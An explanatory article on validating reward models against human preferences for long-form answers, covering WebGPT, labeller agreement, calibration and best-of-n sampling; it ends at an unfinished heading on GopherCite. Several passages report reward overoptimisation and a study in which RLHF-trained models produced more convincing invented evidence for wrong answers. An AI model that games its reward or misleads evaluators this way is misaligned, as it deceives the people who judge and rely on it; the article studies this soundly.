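# Validating reward models against human preferences for long-form answers

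## What is a reward model, and what does validating one mean?

A reward model is a machine-learned model that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. Developers train it to give higher scores to answers people prefer. They use it because human judgement is slow and expensive, and a language model in training produces far more answers than people could read. OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models, calls the score a proxy objective, meaning a substitute for asking people how helpful or accurate a response is.

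Validating a reward model means comparing its predictions with judgements people actually made. Researchers use the word "validating" for at least three different tests, and a reward model can pass one while failing another. This is most likely with long answers, where quality is hard to define and a good answer can take many forms.

### Long answers and the failure of word overlap

Long-form question answering is the task of answering an open question with a paragraph or more of explanation. Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) built its standard early dataset, *ELI5*, from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". A typical question is how jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems. The team kept 272,000 questions that scored at least two (upvotes minus downvotes) and had at least one answer that also scored at least two, and used the highest-voted answer as the reference. These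 answers average 130 words, compared with two in TriviaQA, a quiz dataset from the same period. For 63% of the questions, at least one other answer also met the score threshold, so a new answer could share little with the reference and still be good.

That is a problem for ROUGE, a family of metrics from summarisation research that count the words a text shares with a reference. One variant, ROUGE-L, measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Fan and colleagues reported ROUGE alongside human ratings. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, then built a system that topped the public ELI5 leaderboard and used it to show that a high ROUGE-L score was weak evidence of a good answer. On the validation questions, copying the question out five times scored 20.0. A random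 answer to some other question scored 16.2, about the same as RAG, a real question-answering system, at 16.1. Their own system scored 24.4, above the 21.2 of long human-written answers, but volunteers who compared the two preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%, with the rest ties.

Word overlap also becomes less informative as models improve. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) found that ROUGE agreed with human labellers on about 57% of pairs of summaries from supervised models, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from a model trained on human preferences. Krishna and colleagues concluded that human evaluation of long answers was difficult but necessary. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues) cites this finding as the reason for using human comparisons as the main measure of OpenAI's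 2021 system, which searched the web and answered ELI5 questions with references.

### From comparisons to a score

The raw material of a reward model is a set of comparisons. A labeller reads a question and two answers and marks one as better, or calls them equal. Developers then take a language model that can already write such answers and replace or extend its last layer so that it outputs a single number instead of text. Call the numbers for the two answers r(A) and r(B). The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns them into a probability:

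P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The difference between the two scores is the log-odds of preference, ln(P / (1 − P)). Equal scores mean a 50% preference, a difference of 1 means about 73%, and a difference of 2 means about 88%. Nakano and colleagues measured a 68% preference for their best system over its unoptimised version, which corresponds to a difference of ln(0.68 / 0.32), or about 0.75. The conversion is exact for a single pair of answers but only a summary for a collection of pairs. If people split evenly on half the questions and 86 to 14 on the other half, the overall rate is still 68%, but the average difference is about 0.91.

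Training adjusts the model to reduce a cross-entropy loss, which for each pair is

loss = −ln P(people prefer the answer that the labeller chose)

The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the other and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below, so confident mistakes raise the loss more than confident successes lower it. Nakano and colleagues treated a tie as a soft 50% label, so the loss is the average for the two possible outcomes and is smallest when the scores are equal.

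The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences, and only the differences carry information. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to a question changes no prediction. A score of 3.2 therefore means nothing alone, and comparing scores across questions requires an extra assumption. Stiennon and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the human reference summaries averaged 0.

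### Putting the score to work

Developers usually start with behaviour cloning, which trains a language model by supervised learning to imitate human demonstrations. For WebGPT, these were about 6,000 records of people searching the web and composing answers. Developers use a reward model only after this stage, to improve the answers beyond what imitation achieves.

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model to improve answers. The behaviour-cloned model writes n answers to the same question, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Nakano and colleagues used n = 4, 16 and 64. The method needs no further training, but each delivered answer takes n times as much compute to produce.

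Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model writes an answer, receives the score as a reward, and adjusts its parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left alone, it may drift towards text unlike anything the reward model saw in training, where the scores are unreliable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty. In the version of Stiennon and colleagues, the full reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

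R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that the new model produces far more readily than the old one did has to earn its score. The penalty also discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer.

The average of that logarithm over the new model's own answers is the KL divergence between the two models, measured in nats. It is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the output moves away from the original's. It also provides a common scale for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so best-of-64 is about 3.2 nats from the original model, and reaching 10 nats would take an n of around 60,000. The comparison is rough, and OpenAI cautions that the same number of nats can produce different amounts of improvement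 under the two methods.

### Scorers in 2026

The scorer described so far, which outputs one number from an added layer, is now called a classifier reward model. Many developers instead use a generative judge, a language model that gives its assessment in text. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes one, built on the open model Gemma 4, that outputs a helpfulness score for each of two answers and then a forced ranking. In training, the judge receives 4 points for a correct ranking, loses points as its scores move away from their targets, and loses another half point when the scores contradict the ranking.

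Rubrics are another option, and are common for open questions, where no program can check the answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) covers systems that use them as rewards for long-form writing and question answering. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each question comes with a list of weighted criteria. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose the jellyfish question has a criterion worth 3 for describing the nerve net, one worth 2 for explaining how the animal reacts to touch, and one worth −2 for claiming that jellyfish have no nerve cells. An answer that meets only the first and third criteria scores (3 − 2)/5, or 0.2.

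Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, see legibility as the main appeal of rubrics, since a developer can look up which criterion an answer lost points on. But a rubric score is not a log-odds, so a lead of 0.2 corresponds to no particular probability of preference until someone fits the relation to human comparisons. The meaning of a judge's reported accuracy also depends on who supplied the "correct" verdicts. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from a majority vote of three stronger language models, so their accuracy figures measure agreement with other models, not with people.

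### What "validated" can mean

*From Approximation to Emergence* names three things to check in a reward model: accuracy on held-out pairs, calibration, and the downstream effects of using it. Each supports a different claim.

The most modest claim about a reward model is that it orders pairs of answers as people do. Pairwise accuracy measures this as the share of comparisons not used in training in which the answer people preferred gets the higher score. Chance is 50%, but the realistic ceiling is well below 100% because people disagree with one another. When Stiennon and colleagues applied their larger reward model to news summaries, it matched labellers on 66.5% of pairs, almost as often as the labellers matched each other (66.9%).

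Accuracy doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are. Multiplying every score by ten leaves accuracy unchanged but turns a predicted preference of 68% into 99.9%. A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people prefer the favoured answer, so that among all pairs with a prediction of 70%, people prefer that answer in 70%. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measure calibration with the expected calibration error. To compute it, they sort the predictions into bins, take the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. In their tests of reward models on the benchmark RewardBench 2, calibration correlated strongly but imperfectly with accuracy.

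A reward model's calibration figure can also look good because its errors cancel out. Thies and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecast that gives a 30% chance of rain on two kinds of day, when the true rates are 20% and 40%. The same could happen with a reward model that is overconfident about long answers and underconfident about short ones. A model that gives every pair 50% can also be perfectly calibrated but useless.

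The most ambitious claim is that the reward model predicts which system people will prefer on average, even after developers have optimised those systems against a reward model. Developers usually want to know this, and success on single pairs of answers is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, give evidence that a judge can rank systems much as voters do without agreeing closely with individual votes. They had five generative judges re-judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Agreement with the individual votes was poor, with a median Cohen's kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But two of the judges ranked the nine systems almost as the voters did, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89 and only 2 of the 36 pairs of systems in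 a different order. Individual votes are noisy, and much of the noise cancels over a hundred votes. It does not always cancel, since the worst judge had a tau of 0.17, with 15 pairs out of order. Han and Kim also used existing answers and did not optimise any system against the judges, so their study does not test the harder case, where a system is trained to score well with a judge.

An invented example shows why agreeing with people on pairs is not enough either. Suppose that 49.5% of a model's answers are sound, 49.5% are weak, and 1% are padded, meaning long, assured, full of references, and wrong. The reward model gives weak answers 0, sound answers 1, and padded answers 2. People all agree that sound answers are best and padded ones worst. On random pairs of answers of different kinds, the reward model agrees with people 96% of the time. Suppose we then use it for best-of-n sampling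 and compare the selected answers with single draws from the same model. We count ties as half a win and take the reward model to predict that the higher-scored answer always wins.

| Answers drawn (n) | Padded share of selected answers | Preference rate predicted from scores | Preference rate among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 4% | 72% | 69% |
| 16 | 15% | 78% | 64% |
| 64 | 47% | 86% | 40% |

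The prediction is nearly right at n = 4, but at n = 64 the scores predict a large improvement when people would prefer the unoptimised model. Although the reward model is the same in every row, its one mistake matters more often as n grows, because selection favours the answers the model overrates. Real errors are rarely this simple, but Stiennon and colleagues saw the same pattern in summarisation, where heavy optimisation produced summaries that people liked less.

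The 96% was correct for the pairs it was measured on, but pairwise accuracy depends on which pairs are used. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a benchmark's answers may be a misleading guide to accuracy on the answers a reward model scores in training, which come from the model being trained. In the invented example, the same reward model ranks only 35% of pairs correctly when one of the two answers comes from best-of-64 sampling.

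## How reliable are the human judgements used as the standard?

Errors in the human labels limit what any test of a reward model can show. Labellers may disagree about the same pair of answers, or they may all prefer an answer that is wrong. Disagreement is easy to measure by giving the same pair to several people. Finding shared mistakes requires an outside check of the facts, such as a review by an expert with plenty of time.

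### How WebGPT's labellers compared answers

WebGPT's references were passages it had quoted from web pages while searching. Nakano and colleagues did not ask labellers to research the facts themselves, because they expected this to be difficult and subjective. Labellers judged whether each claim had support, meaning that a reliable reference backed it up or that it was common knowledge. The full procedure had seven steps:

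1. Read the question, and flag it if it is senseless or unsuitable.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate how far the references it relies on can be trusted.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for its level of support and its relevance.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of the rest, and on coherence.
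7. Rate overall usefulness on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "Equally good" in the middle.

The instructions also listed the criteria for the final rating in rough order of priority: unsupported information, whether the answer dealt with the core question, further helpful information, coherence and citation errors, and irrelevant information. A comparison took about 10 minutes on average, so the 21,500 comparisons took roughly 3,600 hours.

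For most of the project, the interface required labellers to complete the whole procedure for only 10% of comparisons. For the rest, they only had to give the final rating. The reward model learned from the final rating alone, with "much better" and "better" merged. The team also tried training it to predict some of the other annotations, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

WebGPT's demonstrations and comparisons came from 56 contractors, ten from the freelancing site Upwork and 46 from the labelling company Surge AI. Most had at least an undergraduate degree, and all went through a paid trial first. Five of them supplied about half of this data. The "human preference" in WebGPT's results is therefore largely the judgement of a few trained people following OpenAI's priorities. Nakano and colleagues worried that their detailed criteria might not match those of real users.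 For the comparison with Reddit answers, they removed the references, hired new contractors, and gave them brief instructions that included checking doubtful claims with a search engine.

### What 73% agreement implies

The researchers completed about 100 comparisons themselves and had every labeller do the same ones. Labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. If one person chose an answer and the other called a tie, the researchers counted half an agreement.

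In the earlier summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons (±2) and researchers agreed with each other on 73% (±4). These rates look similar to WebGPT's, but they exclude any comparison in which either person was indifferent, which tends to raise agreement. If exactly one of the two people called a tie in a fifth of WebGPT's shared comparisons, an overall agreement rate of 73% would mean 79% on the rest.

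Agreement also varied within the summarisation project, from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Researchers reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Some disagreement must therefore come from oversights or different readings of the task, although people who discuss a comparison may also just persuade one another.

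A simple model turns the agreement rate into a limit on a reward model's accuracy. Suppose each pair has a consensus verdict, and each labeller independently matches it with probability p. Two labellers agree when both match it or both miss it:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

The solution above one half is p = (1 + √(2 × 0.73 − 1)) / 2, or about 0.84. So even a reward model that always predicted the consensus would match a single label only about 84% of the time.

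It also follows that 73% is not the ceiling. A perfect predictor would agree with a labeller more often than another labeller does, because only one of the two could be wrong. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) overlooks this. Three experts judged each of its 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for models trained on the labels, and concludes that its own scorer, at 65.7%, has closed most of the gap. Under the simple model, a perfect predictor would match one expert's label 83% of the time and the majority of three experts 92% of the time, which would leave the scorer a lot of room for improvement.

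The 84% figure assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If instead everyone agreed on 46% of pairs and chose at random on the other 54%, labellers would still agree 73% of the time, but the best possible predictor would also match a single label only 73% of the time. Other mixtures of easy and hard pairs with the same agreement rate give a maximum accuracy between 73% and 84%.

A result from Stiennon and colleagues helps to choose between these cases. Single labellers agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority verdict of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and researchers were as reliable as labellers, the majority should have reached 78%. Under the coin-toss model it should have stayed at 72%, because the majority of three random choices is also random. The observed 77% is much closer to the equal-difficulty prediction, so a ceiling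 in the low eighties is plausible for summaries, though long answers may differ.

The assumption that labellers judge independently is more doubtful. WebGPT's labellers had the same instructions and saw the same references, so they could easily miss the same invented detail. The consensus would then be wrong, and p measures how often labellers match the consensus, not how often they are right. Labellers may also have consistent personal preferences. A reward model trained mostly on five people's choices could do well on new labels from those five and worse on anyone else's. The formula also does not account for ties, whereas the 73% figure gives them half credit.

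### Agreement on research reports

Report-length answers are harder to judge than shorter ones. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied human judgements of reports from ScholarQA-CS2 in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. ScholarQA-CS2 is a benchmark of computer science questions on which a language model scores the reports. The score averages four measures: the share of necessary points a report covers, the share of its paragraphs that are relevant, the share of its citations that support their claims (citation precision), and the share of its claims that its citations fully support (citation recall).

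Five experts each ranked three reports at a time by awarding gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Four of the experts had doctorates and one had a master's degree. Each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes. The 200 questions gave 600 pairs of reports. Two experts judged each pair, and they agreed on 55.0% of the pairs.

The 55% agreement rate understates how much the experts agreed, because it counts a pair as a full disagreement when one expert chose a tie and the other preferred an answer. Hwang and colleagues add that agreement rises to 82.9% if such cases get half credit. This can't be right as described, since half credit for all of the remaining 45% would only bring the total to 77.5%. The 82.9% figure is consistent with giving these cases full credit. If that is what the team calculated, the experts chose opposite winners in 17% of pairs, and WebGPT's half-credit rule would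 give an agreement rate of about 69%, not far below WebGPT's own 73%.

The automatic evaluator agreed with the experts on 51.6% of pairs, and on 62.4% of those where the experts agreed with each other. It was better at ranking systems than at judging individual reports. Kendall's tau between its scores and the experts' verdicts was 0.40 for the six systems but 0.25 for individual reports. On the pairs where the experts agreed, the correlations rose to 0.60 and 0.36. Han and Kim found the same pattern in chat comparisons.

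One system, Elicit, caused much of the disagreement. The evaluator ranked it second of six and the experts ranked it fifth, perhaps because Elicit's reports were poorly suited to the single format the team converted all the reports to. Without Elicit, the system-level tau was 0.70 overall and 1.00 where the experts agreed. But five systems make only ten pairs to rank, and the team excluded Elicit after seeing its effect on the results.

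Agreement also varied with the choice of systems, as Hwang and colleagues found when they repeated the analysis on smaller groups:

| Systems compared | Experts agree with each other | Evaluator agrees with experts |
|---|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| One strong, one middling, one weak | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| One strong, one weak | 73.1% | 83.7% |

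In the last row, the evaluator agrees with the experts more often than they agree with each other, which is possible for the reason given above. The same evaluator's agreement rate nearly doubles between the first row and the last, so a high rate is hard to interpret without knowing how different the systems were. Developers usually need to choose between strong systems, where both people and evaluators do worst. Best-of-n sampling is likely to be similarly hard because all the candidates come from one model.

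### Experts and non-experts

WebGPT's labellers were educated but rarely specialists in the subject of a question. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) studied how specialists would judge answers differently. They hired 13 people with degrees in seven fields to compare answers, some written by people and some by GPT-3, to recent Reddit questions. The experts made 260 judgements, spending 15 to 30 minutes per question, and wrote a paragraph to justify each judgement.

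The experts often disagreed with each other. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among several raters, was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. If the two verdicts are equally common, these values correspond to raw agreement of between 70% and 83%. WebGPT's trained labellers were in much the same range, with 73% agreement, or a kappa of about 0.46 on the same assumption. Xu and colleagues do not regard the disagreement as error. Long answers have many qualities, and how to weigh them is partly a matter of taste.

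The experts gave different reasons for their preferences than WebGPT's labellers did. In 50 justifications from each group, experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and labellers 20 times. Experts treated completeness as decisive 12 times and labellers 6 times, while labellers more often decided on conciseness or specific detail. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups. The comparison is rough because the groups judged different questions and the experts' justifications were about three times as long, which left more room to mention any factor. But it makes sense that people who can't assess completeness would rely on qualities they can judge.

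Hwang and colleagues compared two degrees of expertise. In one test, experts picked questions in or near their field. In the other, they wrote questions about topics they knew intimately, often from their own research. The automatic evaluator's overall score matched the experts' preferences on 65.0% of pairs in the first test and 57.3% in the second. Hwang and colleagues conclude that language models judge more like general researchers than like specialists. That is plausible, but the tests used different questions, and they had only 60 and 75 pairs, few enough for chance to explain the difference.

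A follow-up suggests that many expert verdicts are not firm. Experts reviewed 151 cases where they had disagreed with the evaluator about whether a passage was relevant, along with any reasons the evaluator had given. They insisted on their own verdict only about 15% to 17% of the time. Those judging questions near their field tended to switch to the evaluator's verdict, while those judging their own questions more often called the difference subjective.

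Who should set the standard depends on what the reward model is for. Hwang and colleagues recommend deep experts for content that needs specialist knowledge, and near-experts for predicting what general users will think. A reward model that matches one group's judgements well could still predict the other group's badly.

### Do people prefer answers that are true?

Checking whether references support an answer is easier than checking whether the answer is true, and Nakano and colleagues argue that it also makes labels more consistent. But an unreliable source can support a false claim. When asked whether dreaming and making a wish leads to success, WebGPT relied on a poor source and answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues also found that labellers had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations, which are false statements that look plausible at a glance,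 so the team did not directly test whether WebGPT produced fewer of them than GPT-3.

Optimisation could make this worse, because if labellers reward convincing references, a model can gain by choosing ones that are convincing but one-sided. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept a question's assumptions, and they expected the problem to grow with more capable models.

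Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing. For each question about a long story, a language model picked one of two possible answers and argued for it. The team trained the model in two separate runs, one using a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other using a reward model based on human judgements of such arguments. They then gave 35 evaluators the story, the question and the model's argument. The evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right and earned more for correct decisions.

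Training barely changed how often the model was right, but evaluators approved its answers more often, by 9.4 percentage points with the first reward model and 6.0 with the second. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the first reward model and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the second. In a similar experiment with computer programs and a ten-minute limit, this share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. The trained model's invented evidence was more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent.

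Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in Wen and colleagues' code. During training, it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the stories, so they could judge an argument only by whether it sounded right. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design, since real evaluators also can't check everything. But their paper mentioned neither limit and presented the training as standard practice.

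Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave the full stories to both models, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They did not rerun the other two experiments or repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often evaluators would accept the corrected model's wrong answers.

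The original study therefore shows that hurried people accept more false arguments from a model trained to get high scores from a scorer that can't check the facts, not that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. A reward model given only a question and a long answer has a similar limitation, whereas WebGPT's was at least given the references. The human results from before training matter too, because the dispute over reinforcement learning hardly affects them. People accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong answers on these questions, even with the story in front of them and money at stake.

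*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) compares preferences with accuracy on a larger scale than earlier work. It collected 26,804 preferences from more than 736 clinicians, who also rated the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. GPT-OSS 120B had the highest preference score but received a failing grade in 18.4% of its accuracy ratings, compared with 3.3% for DeepSeek-Chat, which ranked third in preference. The models were not all tested on the same cases, so differences between them may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions.

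Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the clinicians' choices from features of the answers. What they call surface features predicted the choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. But these surface features include the clinicians' own ratings of completeness, which Xu's experts treated as a serious reason to prefer an answer. The result is good evidence that preference and accuracy differ, but weaker evidence that clinicians choose for superficial reasons.

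When judging answers, people may also respond to the presence of citations more than to their content. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of users' votes between models that search the web, found that supporting citations raised an answer's chance of winning (coefficient 0.29), but irrelevant citations raised it almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

Researchers may be less easily swayed by citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, made by researchers who could open the sources. After adjusting for length and content, they found that people preferred answers with a wider range of sources but fewer citations overall. Both effects were small. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance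 of winning by 3.5 percentage points. In a second dataset of 169 comparisons, people also penalised citations that did not match the reference list. The study did not measure whether the sources supported the claims, so it doesn't show that researchers avoid the mistake *Search Arena* found.

Few studies directly fact-check the answers people choose, and those that do use small samples. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 responses. It found 12 that made factual claims, and 9 of those 12 contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. The sample is too small to estimate how often this happens. One user in it dismissed correct information about COVID vaccines as propaganda, and better references might not have changed that judgement.

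### Ways to get better judgements

One way to make human judgements more reliable is to give annotators better evidence. For the benchmark *LFQA-E* (2024), annotators first extracted the key information from a supplied reference answer, then checked which of two answers contained more of it. They could start only after reaching 90% consistency on practice items. Using a reference makes the task more objective, but the labels then depend on the reference's quality. It may also be unfair to a good answer that takes a different approach, which is a real risk with open questions.

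Another response is to ask raters about one quality at a time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that when answers have mixed strengths, people form an overall preference on the spot from whichever quality stands out. It recommends rating each quality separately or giving raters explicit instructions, such as to put accuracy before fluency. WebGPT's list of priorities was an early version of such instructions.

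Hwang and colleagues have the clearest evidence for separate ratings. Among experts judging questions near their field, the evaluator's score for covering the necessary points matched overall preferences on only 25.0% of pairs, but it matched the same experts' direct ratings of coverage on 58.3%. The score was measuring something the experts could recognise, even though comparing it with overall preferences had made it look useless. The extra questions roughly doubled the time per comparison, to 90 minutes.

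Separate ratings are not always more reliable, though. *JudgmentBench* (2026) found that people distinguished quality levels better by comparing two outputs than by scoring them against a rubric, and took less than half the time (a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7). When comparing, they chose the higher-quality output 66.9% of the time. About two thirds of that advantage over chance was associated with length, which may reflect a bias or may mean that the better outputs were longer. Length also affects automated judges. When GPT-4o disagreed with the human verdicts in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers, it usually favoured the longer answer.

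Collecting several labels per pair is simpler. If each labeller independently matches the consensus with probability p = 0.84, the majority of three would match it 93% of the time. The extra labels reduce random disagreement but don't catch a false claim that all three labellers believe, so someone still has to check the facts.

Carefully checked labels are expensive. For *ReportLogic* (2026), annotators compared research reports on each quality separately before judging them overall, and an expert reviewed their work. The annotators earned about $28 per item. At that price, labelling all of WebGPT's comparisons would cost about $600,000, while labelling 500 pairs would cost about $14,000. A developer could train a reward model on quick labels and afford a smaller, carefully checked set to test it on.

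## Do people prefer best-of-n answers to behaviour-cloned ones?

In the WebGPT experiment, people preferred the best of 64 answers from a behaviour-cloned model to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. In most later experiments, optimising answers against a reward model also improved on imitation alone. Results differ on whether best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning works better.

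### How the WebGPT experiment worked

Nakano and colleagues trained GPT-3 models with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters to use a text-only web browser. At each step, the model receives the question, the text at its current place on a web page and a summary of its past actions. It then outputs one command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. Browsing ends when the model issues a stop command or reaches a limit on the number of actions or the total length of its quotations. The model then writes an answer from the question and the quotations. A best-of-64 answer is therefore chosen from the results of 64 browsing sessions, which may have found different sources.

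The roughly 6,000 demonstrations were used to train the behaviour-cloned models. Of the 21,500 comparisons, about 16,000 were used to train the reward models and the other 5,500 only for evaluation. Behaviour cloning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning each had a separate set of questions, so during reinforcement learning the reward model scored answers to questions it had not seen in training, as it would in use.

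The team compared answers from whichever models it was testing at the time, mostly 175B ones, and then reused those comparisons to train the reward model. Most of the answers came from behaviour-cloned models, with or without best-of-n sampling, and few came from models trained with reinforcement learning.

### What people preferred

Among the 175B models, the reinforcement-learned version beat the plain behaviour-cloned one 58% of the time, compared with 68% for best-of-64. In log-odds, its gain was 0.32, less than half of best-of-64's 0.75. Applying best-of-n to the reinforcement-learned model worked little better than applying it to the behaviour-cloned one. OpenAI therefore left reinforcement learning out of its final systems.

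Nakano and colleagues also compared the best-of-64 model's answers with ones written by people. Labellers preferred the model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Krishna's system, which used far less compute, had scored 23% against Reddit answers, counting ties as half a win.

The two human evaluations differed in more than the opponent:

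| | Against demonstrators | Against Reddit answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The detailed procedure used for the training comparisons | A short list: accuracy, coherence, overall usefulness |
| References | Shown for both answers | Removed from WebGPT's answers |
| Labellers | Familiar with OpenAI's criteria | New contractors |
| Could labellers guess the source? | Less easily, as the styles were similar | More easily, as the styles differed |

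The Reddit test was closer to how ordinary users judge answers, but Nakano and colleagues put more weight on the test against demonstrators. Without references, even a labeller with a search engine may lack the expertise to check an answer. Some Reddit answers relied on links that labellers were told not to open. Many questions there also get only a few low-effort replies, and people ask for simple, original explanations, which were not what OpenAI wanted labellers to reward. The 69% therefore partly reflects how good Reddit answers are.

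The 56% result is harder to dismiss, because the demonstrators had the same browser and very similar criteria. Nakano and colleagues take it as a sign that human feedback is essential, since a model that only imitates people would not normally beat them. The Bradley–Terry model gives a rough estimate of how much the feedback contributed. If log-odds add across systems, the behaviour-cloned model alone would have beaten the demonstrators only about 37% of the time, and selection raised that to 56%.

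### Why did best-of-n beat reinforcement learning?

Both methods used the same reward model, so the scorer alone can't explain the gap. Nakano and colleagues offer four possible reasons:

1. Best-of-n makes many attempts, and so spends more compute on each question.
2. The web is unpredictable. With many attempts, the system can visit more sites and judge with hindsight which ones were useful.
3. The reward model learned mainly from behaviour-cloned and best-of-n answers, so it may be harder to fool with those than with reinforcement-learned ones.
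4. Reinforcement learning needs careful tuning of its settings, and best-of-n does not.

WebGPT's data cannot fully separate these explanations, but they count against the idea that reinforcement learning merely lacked attempts. If that were the reason, giving the reinforcement-learned model as many attempts as the behaviour-cloned one should have restored its lead, but it didn't. Nakano and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning and best-of-n exploit the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimise, and that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied. When answers are less varied, best-of-n has less to choose from.

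The 175B reinforcement learning run also produced a smaller gain than best-of-64, despite moving much further from the behaviour-cloned model. It stopped at a KL divergence of about 12 nats, compared with 3.2 nats for best-of-64. This may be because the reward model scored unfamiliar answers inaccurately, but poor tuning could also explain it.

Nakano and colleagues don't describe two further experiments that would have helped. Using the same quotations for all 64 answers would have isolated the benefit of more attempts at writing from that of visiting more websites. And if retraining the reward model on reinforcement-learned answers had improved the result, that would have suggested the problem was the reward model's unfamiliarity with such answers.

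### Why the baseline needs tuning

A preference rate depends as much on the baseline as on the new system. Nakano and colleagues used human evaluations and reward model scores to tune the behaviour-cloned model's number of passes through the demonstrations and its sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. This tuning alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning.

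A baseline sampled at too high a temperature can make reinforcement learning look more useful than it is. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's output less random, so some of its apparent benefit may just come from removing noise, which lowering the temperature would have done without further training. If the baseline had been modestly weaker, by 0.3 on the log-odds scale, the same reinforcement-learned model would have won 65% of comparisons instead of 58%.

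### How many answers to draw

OpenAI's three final systems were the 760M model with best-of-4, the 13B model with best-of-16 and the 175B model with best-of-64. To choose them, the team tested whether a given amount of compute per question was better used on a larger model or on more answers from a smaller one. It measured answer quality with a second reward model trained on separate comparisons, because human evaluation of every combination would have been slow and noisy.

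Choosing the best of several answers was worth the extra compute, but only up to a point. Compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of answers, so generating 16 answers from the 13B model takes about 20% more compute than generating one from the 175B model. The 13B best-of-16 system was on the estimated frontier of compute-efficient choices, so it must have scored at least about as well as a single answer from the 175B model.

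A rough calculation shows why the benefit of sampling more answers runs out. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling a behaviour-cloned model's parameters raised its score by about 0.09. Going from 1 answer to 64 raised the score by 0.75, an average of about 0.13 for each of the six doublings, but the later doublings add less. If the scores of a model's answers follow a bell curve, the first doubling adds about 0.18 and the sixth about 0.09, about the same as doubling the model's size. This doesn't explain why the smaller models had smaller efficient values of n. Their reward models were also smaller and may have been worse at choosing the best answer.

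### GopherCite, a second test

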